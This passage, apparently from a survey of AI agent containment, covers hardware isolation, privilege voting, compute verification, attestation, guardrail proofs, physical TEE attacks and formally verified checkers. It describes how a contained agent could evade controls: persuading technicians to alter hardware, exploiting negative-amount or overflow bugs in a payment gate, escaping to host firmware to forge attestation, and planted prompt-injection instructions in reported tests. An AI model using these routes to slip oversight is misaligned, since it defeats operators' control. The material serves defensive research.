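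The supervisor checks each request against lists of permitted files and network destinations, and refuses any request the lists don't cover, without stopping the agent. The agent has only fake passwords, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in approved requests, so an agent that found another way onto the network would have no real passwords to use there. The supervisor also sends its log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection opens only after its record is in the ledger.

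Explicit lists are easier to verify than Guillotine's unspecified detector, but checking against them cannot show whether an upload to a permitted site is theft. Airlock also gives up the physical separation by running both virtual machines on the same processor, so some timing channels remain. Its trusted computing base includes the firmware and a full Linux kernel on the supervisor's side. No commercial processor had the necessary Arm features, so Abdollahi and colleagues emulated them on a development board. Network throughput fell by 51% to 70%, which they expect to matter little for typical agent tasks.

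### Requiring a vote to change privileges

In both designs, a single layer of low-level software controls what the agent can reach, so one flaw there could undo the separation. In *Behind the Last Line of Defense*, Gouveia, Völp and Esteves-Verissimo (2020) try to remove this single point of failure with Midir, an architecture that distributes small wormholes (in Veríssimo's sense) across a chip.

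A many-core chip consists of tiles connected by an on-chip network. Each tile holds a processor core with its caches, or some other component. Midir puts a hardware unit called T2H2 between each tile and the network. Work inside a tile doesn't pass through the unit, so it runs at full speed. When a tile requests access to anything outside it, such as memory or a device, the unit checks its registers for a matching permission, called a capability, and silently drops the request if there is none.

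On an ordinary chip, an attacker who controls the operating system's kernel can edit the memory tables and gain access to everything. In Midir, no tile can write to the capability registers directly. Copies of the hypervisor run on 2*f* + 1 tiles, and a voting circuit changes a register only when *f* + 1 copies agree. Suppose an agent runs on one tile and three copies of the hypervisor run on three others. If an attacker takes over one copy and uses it to propose giving the agent access to the network card, the other two reject the proposal and the register does not change.

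After any disagreement, the circuit stops accepting votes and preserves the proposals. The copies record which of them differed from the majority, then vote to reset the circuit. In the smaller of two versions, the circuit stores one proposal from the current leader, locks it, and collects a yes or no from each copy. All the copies read the same locked text, so the leader cannot send them different proposals. The other version stores and compares proposals from all the copies. It needs more memory and circuitry, but it can reach a decision without repeating a vote after a bad proposal.

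Gouveia and colleagues built a prototype on a development board and report that their replicated hypervisor was about ten times as fast as MinBFT. The guarantee assumes that a T2H2 unit can fail only by crashing, which they justify by its simplicity, and that the network on the chip delivers messages unchanged. It also assumes that at most *f* copies of the hypervisor are compromised. To make this more likely, they suggest using different software versions and cores from different makers.

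The votes decide which tiles have access to what. Once an agent's tile has a capability for the network card, T2H2 passes on every message the agent sends to the card, so the system still needs a gate to judge each message. Midir could protect that gate by giving only the gate's tile access to the card.

### Checking how computing power is used

FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees") would put each AI accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small guarantee processor, and all data and instructions going in or out would pass through that processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the design as a way to help rival states make agreements about AI that each can verify without learning the other's secrets. The idea came from Dalrymple, who also led the proposal for guaranteed safe AI.

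The guarantee processor checks how the owner uses the computing power. It might confirm that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, or that the chip is in an agreed country. It does not check whether an agent's payment is fraudulent or its robot arm is moving too fast. Its closest connection to agents is a rule that a model may run only with certain safeguards in place, which could include an action gate.

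If the owner breaks a rule or fails to install an update required, say, every three months, the guarantee processor can block the accelerator. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. It may also destroy the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that data centres would normally accept an extra cost of about 1% to 2%, and 5% if regulation required it. They roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between accelerators would take about 3% of an Nvidia H100's computing power.

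The system was meant to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but the report's estimates make this unlikely for the most secure version, which builds the guarantee processor into the accelerator. Such accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier, counting from the day a manufacturer starts work. If work had started in April 2025, when the report appeared, that would have happened at the end of 2028 at the earliest. A modified network card could reach existing machines sooner, though an attacker might find it easier to disconnect.

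*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) working draft by Cankaya, covers the same kind of agreement. Cankaya thinks rival states will never both trust the same complex chip, and proposes a system that doesn't require them to. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and compute hashes of it. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the servers' owner stores the traffic.

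Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching traffic into a sealed room in the data centre. At least three computers there, one trusted by each state and one by a third party, rerun the AI calculation and compare their results. The result leaves the room only if they agree. The owner also gets a copy of everything the taps and these computers send out, and recomputes it to check that it contains no secrets. Both sides must trust the parts that copy the light signals and keep them flowing one way, but these contain no digital logic. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.

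This system relies on deterrence, because it does not block anything and a missing record or a mismatch only leads to an investigation afterwards. If the inspectors rerun one calculation in a thousand, a state that secretly runs 3,000 forbidden ones has about a 5% chance of escaping every sample (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). That could deter a state that needs thousands of calculations to gain an advantage. But the same sampling would miss a single harmful action by an agent, such as wiring money abroad, 99.9% of the time.

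### Chip makers and maintenance staff

The table compares what exists, what it costs and whom or what the operator has to trust.

| Design | What exists | Cost | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustGuard | Sentry on an FPGA, speed simulated | About 15% slower, 41% more energy | The Sentry and its maker, whoever signs the programs |
| Guillotine | Design on paper | Extra cores, memory and buses, no figures | The chip maker, the hypervisor, the detector, three of seven administrators |
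| Airlock | Prototype with emulated Arm features | Network throughput down 51–70% | The chip maker, the firmware, the supervisor and its Linux kernel |
| Midir | Prototype on a development board | A unit for each tile, 2*f* + 1 tiles for the hypervisor | The chip maker, the T2H2 units, the on-chip network, *f* + 1 hypervisor copies |
| FlexHEG | Design on paper, plus a prototype that measures power use | Target of 1–2% | Makers of the guarantee processor and enclosure, whoever approves updates |
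| MIRI's system | Working draft | Target below 10%, ideally below 1% | Each side's own chips, the optical parts, guards and inspectors |

Every design assumes that at least one chip contains the circuits its designers specified, which is very hard to confirm. Researchers have shown that a factory can plant a backdoor by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give transistors their electrical properties. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, and Cankaya considers it nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Zhang and colleagues mention an attack during manufacture that could compromise Intel's random number generator, which would make secret keys guessable. Arms control researchers have worked for three decades on electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely minimal chips.

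This weakens one of Petrie and Aarne's proposed safeguards, scanning randomly selected chips and comparing them with a published design. Two of their other ideas are less affected. With an FPGA, the buyer can vary the arrangement of the circuits, so a saboteur would have trouble knowing where to put a backdoor. Alternatively, each enclosure could contain three guarantee processors that come from different makers and decide by majority vote.

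The Sentry is a separate device, so a buyer can choose one from a different manufacturer than the processor's. The T2H2 units are part of the chip they control and come from the same factory. However, an attacker can tamper with a cable between two devices much more easily than with a connection inside a chip.

An operator who only wants to contain an agent can trust commercial chips more than a treaty inspector can. A state that wants to cheat may have enough influence over a chip factory to get a backdoor added, but an agent normally has no influence over a chip made before the agent existed. Accidental flaws are still a danger, because a capable agent may find them.

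An agent may also influence the people who maintain its machine. Mickens and colleagues consider a model that persuades a technician to alter the machine's hardware or attach more. Inspectors would have to look for added equipment as well as damage to existing equipment. Zhang and colleagues assume that no attacker can physically reach the Sentry, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude all physical attacks.

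The FlexHEG enclosure is meant to keep technicians out, which makes repairs difficult. If 72 accelerators shared one enclosure and each had a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 97%. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that nobody has to open the enclosure. They also think that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

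Cankaya relies mainly on cameras, random inspections and guards from different backgrounds who watch one another, with seals and enclosures as an extra layer. That may be practical for a few large data centres under a treaty. But a company that rents a machine in someone else's data centre cannot post guards or open the case, so its evidence about the checker has to come from the machine itself.

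## Proving remotely that the checker ran

Attestation lets a remote party check which program a machine has loaded. Suppose the payment gate with the daily limit of 1,000 euros runs in a trusted execution environment on a rented server. Before the payment service accepts the gate's signatures, it needs evidence that the signing key belongs to this gate and not to a copy without the limit.

### From a measurement to a signed report

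1. The payment service compiles the gate's source code and computes the hash that the finished program should have. This is the expected measurement.
2. When the server loads the gate, the hardware hashes the code and stores the result where ordinary software cannot change it.
3. The payment service sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The gate creates a private key for signing orders and a public key for checking them. It asks the hardware for a report and supplies the nonce and a hash of the public key.
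5. The hardware combines these with the measurement and signs the report. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the manufacturer.
6. The payment service checks the certificates, the measurement, the nonce and the hash of the public key. If everything matches, it accepts orders signed with the gate's key.

The nonce prevents the operator from presenting an old report after replacing the gate. The hash of the public key prevents the operator from attaching a different key to a fresh report from a genuine gate.

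A valid report proves which code the hardware loaded, on what kind of processor and with which firmware. The nonce proves that the hardware produced the report after the payment service requested it. None of this shows the code is correct, since a gate with a bug has a hash like any other program. If the daily limit is in a settings file that the measurement doesn't cover, the operator can raise it to a million euros and every check will still pass. Even a correct gate with a sensible limit will sign a payment for a forged invoice.

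The measurement is taken when the program loads, so it does not change if an attacker later exploits a bug to alter the running gate. A report about the gate also does not rule out that the agent has another way to pay.

Forough and colleagues stress that attestation is useful only to someone who can interpret it, because a matching hash means little to a person who doesn't know what the code does. They also point out that protecting one component doesn't protect the rest of an agent's pipeline. They list attestation for long chains of agents as an open problem.

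### Proof that a guardrail ran

People who use an agent online usually have only the developer's word that it has any safeguards. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can prove, without revealing the agent's private prompts, that a particular guardrail ran. A guardrail here is a checker that screens an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls.

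The developer places an open-source wrapper program in an enclave, the isolated part of a trusted execution environment. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings. After the hardware measures the wrapper, the developer loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. All the agent's inputs and answers pass through the wrapper, along with any tool calls that the guardrail covers.

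For a message *x* and an answer *r*, the wrapper requests a report that includes Hash(*x*, *r*). The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the published code, and recomputes this hash from the conversation. This prevents the developer from editing the answer afterwards or attaching the report to a different exchange. The check takes about 5 milliseconds and works offline.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Users of these enclaves have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. The researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the report in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the user's check detected every change. The table gives average times in milliseconds for two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki checks factual claims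 by searching the web.

| Step | Without enclave | With enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 | 547 | 29.7% |
| Agent's answer in the same test | 2,050 | 2,828 | 38.0% |
| Loki check | 15,964 | 20,408 | 27.8% |
| Agent's answer in the same test | 1,930 | 2,408 | 24.8% |

Creating the report added about 98 milliseconds. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small server that could run the agent without an enclave. It cost more mainly because the enclave's memory has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment, including a Linux kernel.

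The wrapper called all the AI models, including Llama Guard 3, through outside services rather than running them in the enclave. The report therefore proves that the wrapper contained the code to send text to the service running Llama Guard 3 and apply its verdict, but the user has to decide whether to trust that service.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and in their tests Llama Guard 3 recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and look for ways to fool it. A financial news agent, for example, could then give false advice along with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues recommend that users ask for proof of a guardrail that the wider community has tested and considers best practice.

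Finally, Jin and colleagues warn that the agent runs in the same enclave as the guardrail, so a flaw in the wrapper might let the agent execute commands there and bypass the check. They suggest letting developers load only prompts and other text that cannot run as a program. This is a sensible precaution, because the enclave's hardware protects the guardrail from the server but not from the agent.

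### Several agents in one confidential virtual machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform designed to provide that missing barrier. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, whose memory the cloud operator cannot read. AMD's processors can divide such a machine into privilege levels, and Omega's design uses three. A trusted monitor at the highest level measures the software as it starts and sets permissions for the levels below. The middle level contains the orchestrator, which launches the agents and checks their actions. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level, without direct access to the network or disk, so every tool call must go through the orchestrator.

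Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be simpler, but each takes about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per server. Omega starts an agent in about a tenth of a second.

Attesting everything would also be slow, taking 25.7 seconds in total: 8.3 for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for the user's input and the result. Omega therefore attests the platform once, measures each model and agent at first use, and stores the results. For later requests, it measures only the input, the policy and the result, and combines these measurements with the stored ones and a new nonce. The final report also covers the model, because the model runs inside Omega on an Nvidia H100 that has its own attestation.

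Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts a report, the result came from a genuine Omega system, even if an attacker controls the network. The proof covers the message exchange and assumes that the hardware's own reports are genuine.

The orchestrator applies policies such as "call the purchase function at most once". Bodea and colleagues tested this by planting hostile instructions in the agents' context for five kinds of attack and writing a policy against each. Between 90% and 100% of attempts succeeded without the policies, depending on the attack, and none succeeded with them, although one policy relied on the user to refuse a suspicious transfer. Because the researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the policies, the test shows that the orchestrator applies its rules but not that an operator would think of the right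 ones in advance.

The largest model made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts without hostile instructions and 71.2% of prompts with them. The latter figure rose to 81% when the policies were active. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model to respond. On a benchmark of web tasks, each step took on average 36% longer than with ordinary containers, but 5% to 20% less time than with a confidential virtual machine for each agent.

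However, the prototype in these tests had neither the privilege levels nor the measured startup. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that switching between levels would slow the agents by at most 0.03%, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. But they have not yet tested the barrier that would protect the orchestrator from the agents. The trusted computing base is also large, because the middle level consists of Linux and an orchestrator written in Python.

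### Signed reports on what an agent does

Omega's attestation identifies an agent's code and model, but hostile text can redirect the agent without changing either. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes signed reports about the agent's behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, is for supercomputers, where an agent usually inherits all the permissions of the scientist who starts it.

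In AEGIS, each agent gets a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and sets limits on data volume, memory and running time. AEGIS ties the profile to the agent's job number so that nobody can substitute a more permissive one. A monitoring program on each machine records the agent's system calls and, by default, sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares the summary with the profile and checks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to files, pause it, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

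Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them. The median detection delay was about half a second, because they launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting period. With a report every 10 seconds, the delay rose to 5 seconds. At the default setting, the verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. Recording system calls added more overhead, increasing the time to read files by 28.3% in a worst-case test that only read files. In simulations with a mixed workload, the total overhead was 1.1% for 10 agents and 4.0% for 500.

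AEGIS detects violations after they begin, so some data leaks before it detects them. The median leak ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is a negligible part of a genomics dataset but more than a typical encryption key, which is 32 bytes. A gate that checks each message before releasing it would better protect keys and passwords.

There were no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, which is encouraging, but a test this small could easily miss a false-alarm rate of a few per cent.

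Li and colleagues use the word "attestation" but describe no hardware anchor. The monitoring program signs its own summaries, and they assume that this program and the operating system's kernel are trustworthy. An agent that took over the kernel could send false summaries. Metere's runtime for supercomputers stores its signing key in a hardware device, which would prevent the agent from copying the key, but the device would still sign a false summary. The operator would also need hardware attestation of the kernel and the monitoring program, and a kernel that withstands attack after it has loaded.

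### Physical attacks on the hardware

All hardware attestation depends on keeping the signing keys secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks in which a device added to a server's memory connection can expose protected data. WireTap and Battering RAM affect servers with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail affects those with the newer DDR5.

| Attack | Affected products | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
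| WireTap | Intel SGX | Theft of attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, theft of SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, indirectly Nvidia's confidential computing | Theft of keys, forged attestation reports |

These attacks are cheap. The Battering RAM module costs under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment for less than 1,000 dollars, while an earlier estimate for this kind of attack was about 170,000 dollars. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks classed as fully up to date, and could then use it to sign reports for programs that ran without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer, while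 the AI workload ran unprotected.

The manufacturers don't dispute the results but say their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel says it will not list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities and refers to a document it published in 2021. It adds that a memory integrity mode on its newer server processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says the attack is out of scope and that AMD plans no mitigation. AMD considers another physical attack, on its security processor, out of scope too, but its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware fixes for that attack from December 2025.

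Chuang and colleagues argue that these limits don't match how customers use the products. The manufacturers rely on the data centre's operator to keep attackers away from the machines, but many customers use trusted execution environments to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine in any location if it presents a valid report. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future because, they report, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors.

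A stolen key can also sign reports for other machines. If the payment service accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker could use the key from one badly guarded server anywhere to run a fake gate. Some networks have begun to accept only particular processors, or only those in a known cloud data centre. Intel similarly advises anyone who relies on attestation to find out how the platform is physically protected. These checks are a reasonable remedy, but they mean trusting the data centre's staff again.

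### When the suspect is the agent

These attacks matter most when the machine's owner is the suspect. A developer who keeps a server in the office and wants to fake a guardrail has physical access and unlimited time, and the equipment may cost less than the server. If the developer rents the machine from a cloud company, only that company's staff can reach the hardware, so an outsider can rely on attestation much more, as long as the staff are honest.

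An agent cannot attach a device to a circuit board. It would have to persuade or pay someone to do it, a risk Guillotine's designers also considered. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. A capable agent might do that itself, but it would still need a person to attach the device. For an owner who mainly fears the agent, physical attacks are therefore a much smaller concern than ordinary software flaws.

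Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that an attack called Fabricked lets a malicious cloud host read the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines, which are protected by SEV-SNP, and forge their attestation reports. The attack uses the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted, so SEV-SNP was supposed to withstand it. An agent confined to a virtual machine would first have to escape to the host and gain control of its firmware. An agent that already has administrator rights on the host would be much closer to carrying out the attack.

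Software on the host can also observe a protected program's patterns of memory use, which may reveal secrets. AMD's *TDXRay* and *SNPeek* respond to two research toolkits that do this, the first for Intel's TDX and the second for AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD considers the techniques out of scope for its products and recommends constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on secret values. Such code is easier to write for a small payment gate than for a language model.

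An owner who suspects the agent must also decide what the hardware should protect. Putting the gate in the trusted execution environment and leaving the agent outside protects the gate even from an agent with administrator rights. If the agent is inside and the owner is outside, the same hardware stops the owner from examining the agent's memory. Guillotine's hypervisor, for example, could not do its job if the model ran in a confidential virtual machine that the hypervisor could not read. Omega puts both the agents and the orchestrator inside to keep the cloud operator out, which makes its untested privilege levels especially important.

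Even if the gate runs inside the trusted hardware and the agent runs outside it, the agent can still switch the gate off. This is safe for payments, because the payment service then receives no valid orders and sends no money. A robot arm needs a separate mechanism that halts the arm if the gate stops responding. An owner whose machine is in the same building can put the gate on a separate small computer and inspect the cables, which avoids most of the attacks in this section.

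The agent's easiest way around the spending limit may be a bug in the gate. If the gate mishandles negative amounts, for instance, the agent could use a negative payment to reduce the day's total and then spend more than 1,000 euros. The payment service would still accept the attestation, because the measurement would match the published code.

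## Formal proof that the checker is correct

An engineer who tries to prove the gate correct should discover the mistake with negative amounts, if they are proving the right statement. A machine-checked proof is a chain of small logical steps, and a program called a proof checker tests each step against fixed rules. The statement to be proved is called the specification, and it has to come from somebody who knows what the gate is for.

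Suppose the gate adds each requested amount to the day's total and signs the order if the result is at most 1,000 euros. The engineer might specify that the stored total never exceeds 1,000. The code satisfies this, and the proof is short. But an agent can request −500 euros, then 1,000, then 500. The stored total goes from −500 to 500 to 1,000, and if the payment service ignores the negative order, it pays out 1,500 euros. A better specification is that the positive amounts the gate signs in one day add up to at most 1,000 euros. An engineer who tries to prove this will find that the proof fails for negative requests, so the gate has to refuse them.

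### From the specification to the chip

Even with the better specification, the proof can miss an error if it treats amounts as whole numbers of any size. Many programs store a number in 32 bits, which allows values up to 2,147,483,647. If the gate counts in cents and has already approved one cent, a request for 21,474,836.47 euros pushes the sum past this value. On most processors, the sum then wraps round to a large negative number. This is below the limit, so the gate signs the order. To rule this out, the proof has to use the arithmetic of the programming language the gate is written in.

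A complete argument for the gate needs four links:

1. The specification expresses what the company wants.
2. The source code satisfies the specification.
3. The compiled program does what the source code means.
4. The processor executes the program as its manual describes.

Nobody can prove the first link formally, because what people want is not a formal statement. Any other link that lacks a proof becomes an assumption, and the compiler or the chip then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

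### The seL4 kernel

The best-documented example of such a chain is seL4, a kernel (the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware). It provides only basic mechanisms for allocating memory and processor time and for letting programs communicate. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

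The first proof that seL4's C code meets its specification was finished in 2009. It took 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of code, or about 24 lines of proof per line of C. Heiser puts the work at 11 person-years, not counting tools that other projects can reuse. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design, programming and new research. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

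| Link | Proved | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | The specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability | Users need no other properties |
| Specification to C code | The C code meets the specification | The assembly and start-up code are correct |
| C code to compiled program | The compiled program means the same as the C code | The tools that establish this are correct |
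| Compiled program to chip | Nothing about an actual chip | The chip follows its formal description, and nobody interferes with it physically |

The third link removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. The usual compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and the definition of C is ambiguous, so the compiled kernel might not behave as the proof about the C code assumes. A separate set of tools therefore proves that it does.

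The original proof left out about 1,200 lines of start-up code in C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof still applies only to a single processor core, and not every property holds on every platform. According to the seL4 Foundation's *sel4 verification*, 18 of the 32 available configurations had proofs in 2024. A buyer who reads that a product "uses seL4" therefore has to find out which configuration it uses.

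The proofs also don't rule out leaks through timing. An agent that shares a chip with the payment gate might learn something about the signing key from traces in the cache, even though the kernel prevents it from reading the key directly. The proposed remedy is called time protection. In June 2026, Sison was still working on obstacles to verifying it (*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*).

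Other gaps have closed during 2026. In March, Heiser listed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors as unfinished, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* has since reported its completion. It also reports a proof, so far only on RISC-V processors, that the version of seL4 that controls processor time meets its specification at the code level. This version can, for example, limit a network driver to 2 microseconds in every 10. The same mechanism could keep a busy agent from delaying its checker.

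The release of seL4 17.0.0 shows why the unproved parts matter. Its developers fixed problems in unverified configurations. In verified configurations, they audited code that the proofs don't cover. Some of the changes affect security, and Anthropic had reported a number of the problems. An attacker with tools like Anthropic's would presumably search the same places.

### Building a checker on a verified kernel

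An operator could run the agent and its Linux system in one virtual machine and the payment gate in a separate program, and let only the gate communicate with the network driver. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a start-up program that reads a list of access rights and provably configures the system to match it, although only some configurations support this. The kernel would then prevent the agent from altering the gate or bypassing it, which covers two of Anderson's three requirements. The gate's code would still need a proof, and so would the driver's if the guarantee is to cover what leaves the machine.

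These proofs may take far less work than the kernel's. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. A gate of 500 lines is one seventeenth the size of the C code in the first proof. If its specification shrinks in proportion, the proof would take one person about two weeks (11 person-years divided by 17²). That estimate is surely too optimistic, because some of the work, such as describing the network card formally, doesn't shrink with the gate. Based on early attempts, Heiser also reports that verifying components of this size with automated tools looks feasible, since seL4 keeps them separate and engineers can verify them one at a time.

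### From one counter to a whole system

MinBFT needs only 2*f* + 1 replicas because each has a trusted counter, but a proof that the counter on one machine is correct doesn't establish that different replicas agree on what to accept. *Asphalion* (Vukotic, Rahli and Esteves-Veríssimo, 2019) presents a framework, built with the proof checker Coq, that connects the counter's correctness to agreement among replicas.

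The logic describes a run of the system as a set of events, each on one machine. In each event, the machine may handle a message as its program prescribes, do something arbitrary without using its counter, or do something arbitrary that includes a call to its counter. After any arbitrary event, one can no longer assume anything about the machine's ordinary software, but can still use the logic to work out the state of its counter.

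Vukotic and colleagues demonstrate the method on Micro, a simplified MinBFT with a leader and two backups. As in MinBFT, the leader's counter certifies each request with the next number, and the backups accept no gaps in the numbering. They prove that if the backups accept two requests with the same number, the requests are identical.

Suppose the leader is hostile, and backup B accepts a payment to Smith while backup C accepts a payment to Jones, both with the number 47. The proof shows that this cannot happen:

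1. B must have a certificate that links Smith's payment to 47, and C must have one that links Jones's payment to 47.
2. Both certificates carry the signature of the leader's counter, which nobody can forge. The leader's counter must therefore have issued both at some earlier time.
3. If it issued them in the same event, they are the same certificate, because the counter issues only one certificate per event.
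4. If it issued Smith's first, its stored number was at least 47 afterwards. The stored number never goes down, and a new certificate always gets a higher number than the stored one. Jones's certificate would therefore have the number 48 or more. The same argument applies if Jones's came first.
5. The two certificates must therefore be the same one. A certificate belongs to only one request, so Smith's payment and Jones's payment would have to be the same payment, which they are not.

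The argument doesn't depend on the rest of the leader's software, so it holds even if an agent has taken over everything on that machine except the counter. Vukotic and colleagues call this step lifting, because it raises properties of the counter to the level of the whole system. They proved the general version once and reused it for Micro and for two versions of MinBFT.

Lifting also has to work within a single machine. An engineer can easily prove that a counter running by itself never goes down, but a hostile machine may send it requests at any time and in any order. Vukotic and colleagues prove that whatever the machine does, the counter ends up in a state that its own code could have reached through some sequence of requests. A property that holds for every sequence of requests therefore also holds inside the hostile machine. This version of the theorem applies only if the counter doesn't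 call other components.

The framework and the MinBFT proofs took about one person-year and roughly 36,500 lines, excluding code reused from an earlier project. The work also simplified half of MinBFT's published proof. That half relied on a replica common to two quorums and considered four cases, depending on whether that replica and the leader were correct. The new proof traces both certificates back to the leader's counter, so it does not need these cases.

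However, the proofs cover only normal operation, not what happens when the replicas replace their leader, and they don't show that a client ever gets an answer. The logic distinguishes components that can only crash from components that can misbehave in any way. Handling differences in timing is left to future work, so the logic can't yet be used to prove that a wormhole meets a deadline.

The step from Coq to a running program is also unproven. Vukotic and colleagues generated OCaml code from their Coq definitions and ran the counters in Intel's SGX. The proof assumes that nobody can tamper with the counter. If an attacker could restore an old copy of its state, the stored number would go down and step 4 would fail, even though the proof would still be valid. Bessani and colleagues therefore want designers to state a trusted component's properties explicitly, as assumptions in the proof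 of the protocol that uses it.

### Tests derived from a model of motion

A proof about a robot has to include the physics of its motion. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex in 2014. It starts from a formally verified model that combines a controller with equations of motion, and derives tests that a small program can run while the robot operates.

Take a cart that moves towards an obstacle at speed *v*. It can accelerate at up to *A*, it can brake at *b*, and its controller chooses a new command at least every *ε* seconds. A proof about this model shows that the cart never hits the obstacle if the controller permits acceleration only when the distance *d* satisfies

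*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) + (1 + *A*/*b*)(*vε* + *Aε*²/2),

and otherwise brakes. The right-hand side is the distance the cart covers in one period at full acceleration, plus the distance it then needs to stop. At 1 metre per second, with *A* = 1 m/s², *b* = 2 m/s² and *ε* = 0.1 seconds, it comes to 0.41 metres. An untrusted agent can propose the commands, and the checker only has to evaluate this inequality. This resembles the Simplex switching rule, but here the test comes with a proof that it is sufficient.

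ModelPlex also derives a test of whether sensor readings fit the model. It starts with the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous reading to the current one, and uses proof steps to reduce that statement to arithmetic. For example, if the cart brakes for 0.1 seconds from 1 metre per second, the model predicts a speed of 0.8 metres per second. If the wheels slip and the sensor shows 0.95, no run of the model leads to that reading, so the test fails and a fallback takes over.

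By then, the original guarantee no longer applies. From 0.95 metres per second, the cart should stop within 0.23 metres, but if the slipping wheels brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 0.90 metres. Detecting the slip doesn't shorten that distance. To keep a guarantee on a slippery floor, the designer has to put the weaker braking into the model from the start, which makes the cart more cautious everywhere. The test also relies on the sensors, so a false reading that happens to fit the model will pass.

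VeriPhy, which Bohrer, Tan and colleagues presented in 2018, extends the proof down to machine code. The proof about the cart uses exact real numbers, which a processor can only approximate. VeriPhy therefore calculates a lower and an upper bound for each quantity and permits an action only if the inequality holds across the whole range. It compiles these tests with CakeML, a compiler with its own machine-checked proof. Bohrer and colleagues ran the compiled code on an ordinary small robot. Users must still trust the sensors, the motors and the processor.

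### The chip underneath

A root of trust is the component that protects a machine's most important keys and checks the first code the machine loads. Most commercial ones have closed designs. OpenTitan, a project that Google and the non-profit company lowRISC announced in 2019, publishes its circuit designs, firmware and tests so that outsiders can look for mistakes.

An open design is easier to examine, but openness doesn't prove it correct. OpenTitan's engineers rely mainly on simulations with large numbers of test inputs, and use formal tools to check selected properties of some blocks. lowRISC has also published work on proving that the project's processor core, Ibex, follows a formal model of the RISC-V instruction set. These proofs cover parts of the design. A complete proof would also have to cover the firmware and the connections between the blocks.

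In 2021, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues connected all these layers for a much simpler device, which switches a light bulb on and off in response to network messages. A single Coq proof covers its application, driver, compiler and RISC-V processor. A speed limiter for a robot arm need not be much more complicated, although a payment gate would also need cryptography. Even this proof covers only the design, so the buyer still has to trust the factory to build it correctly.

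### Proofs written by AI

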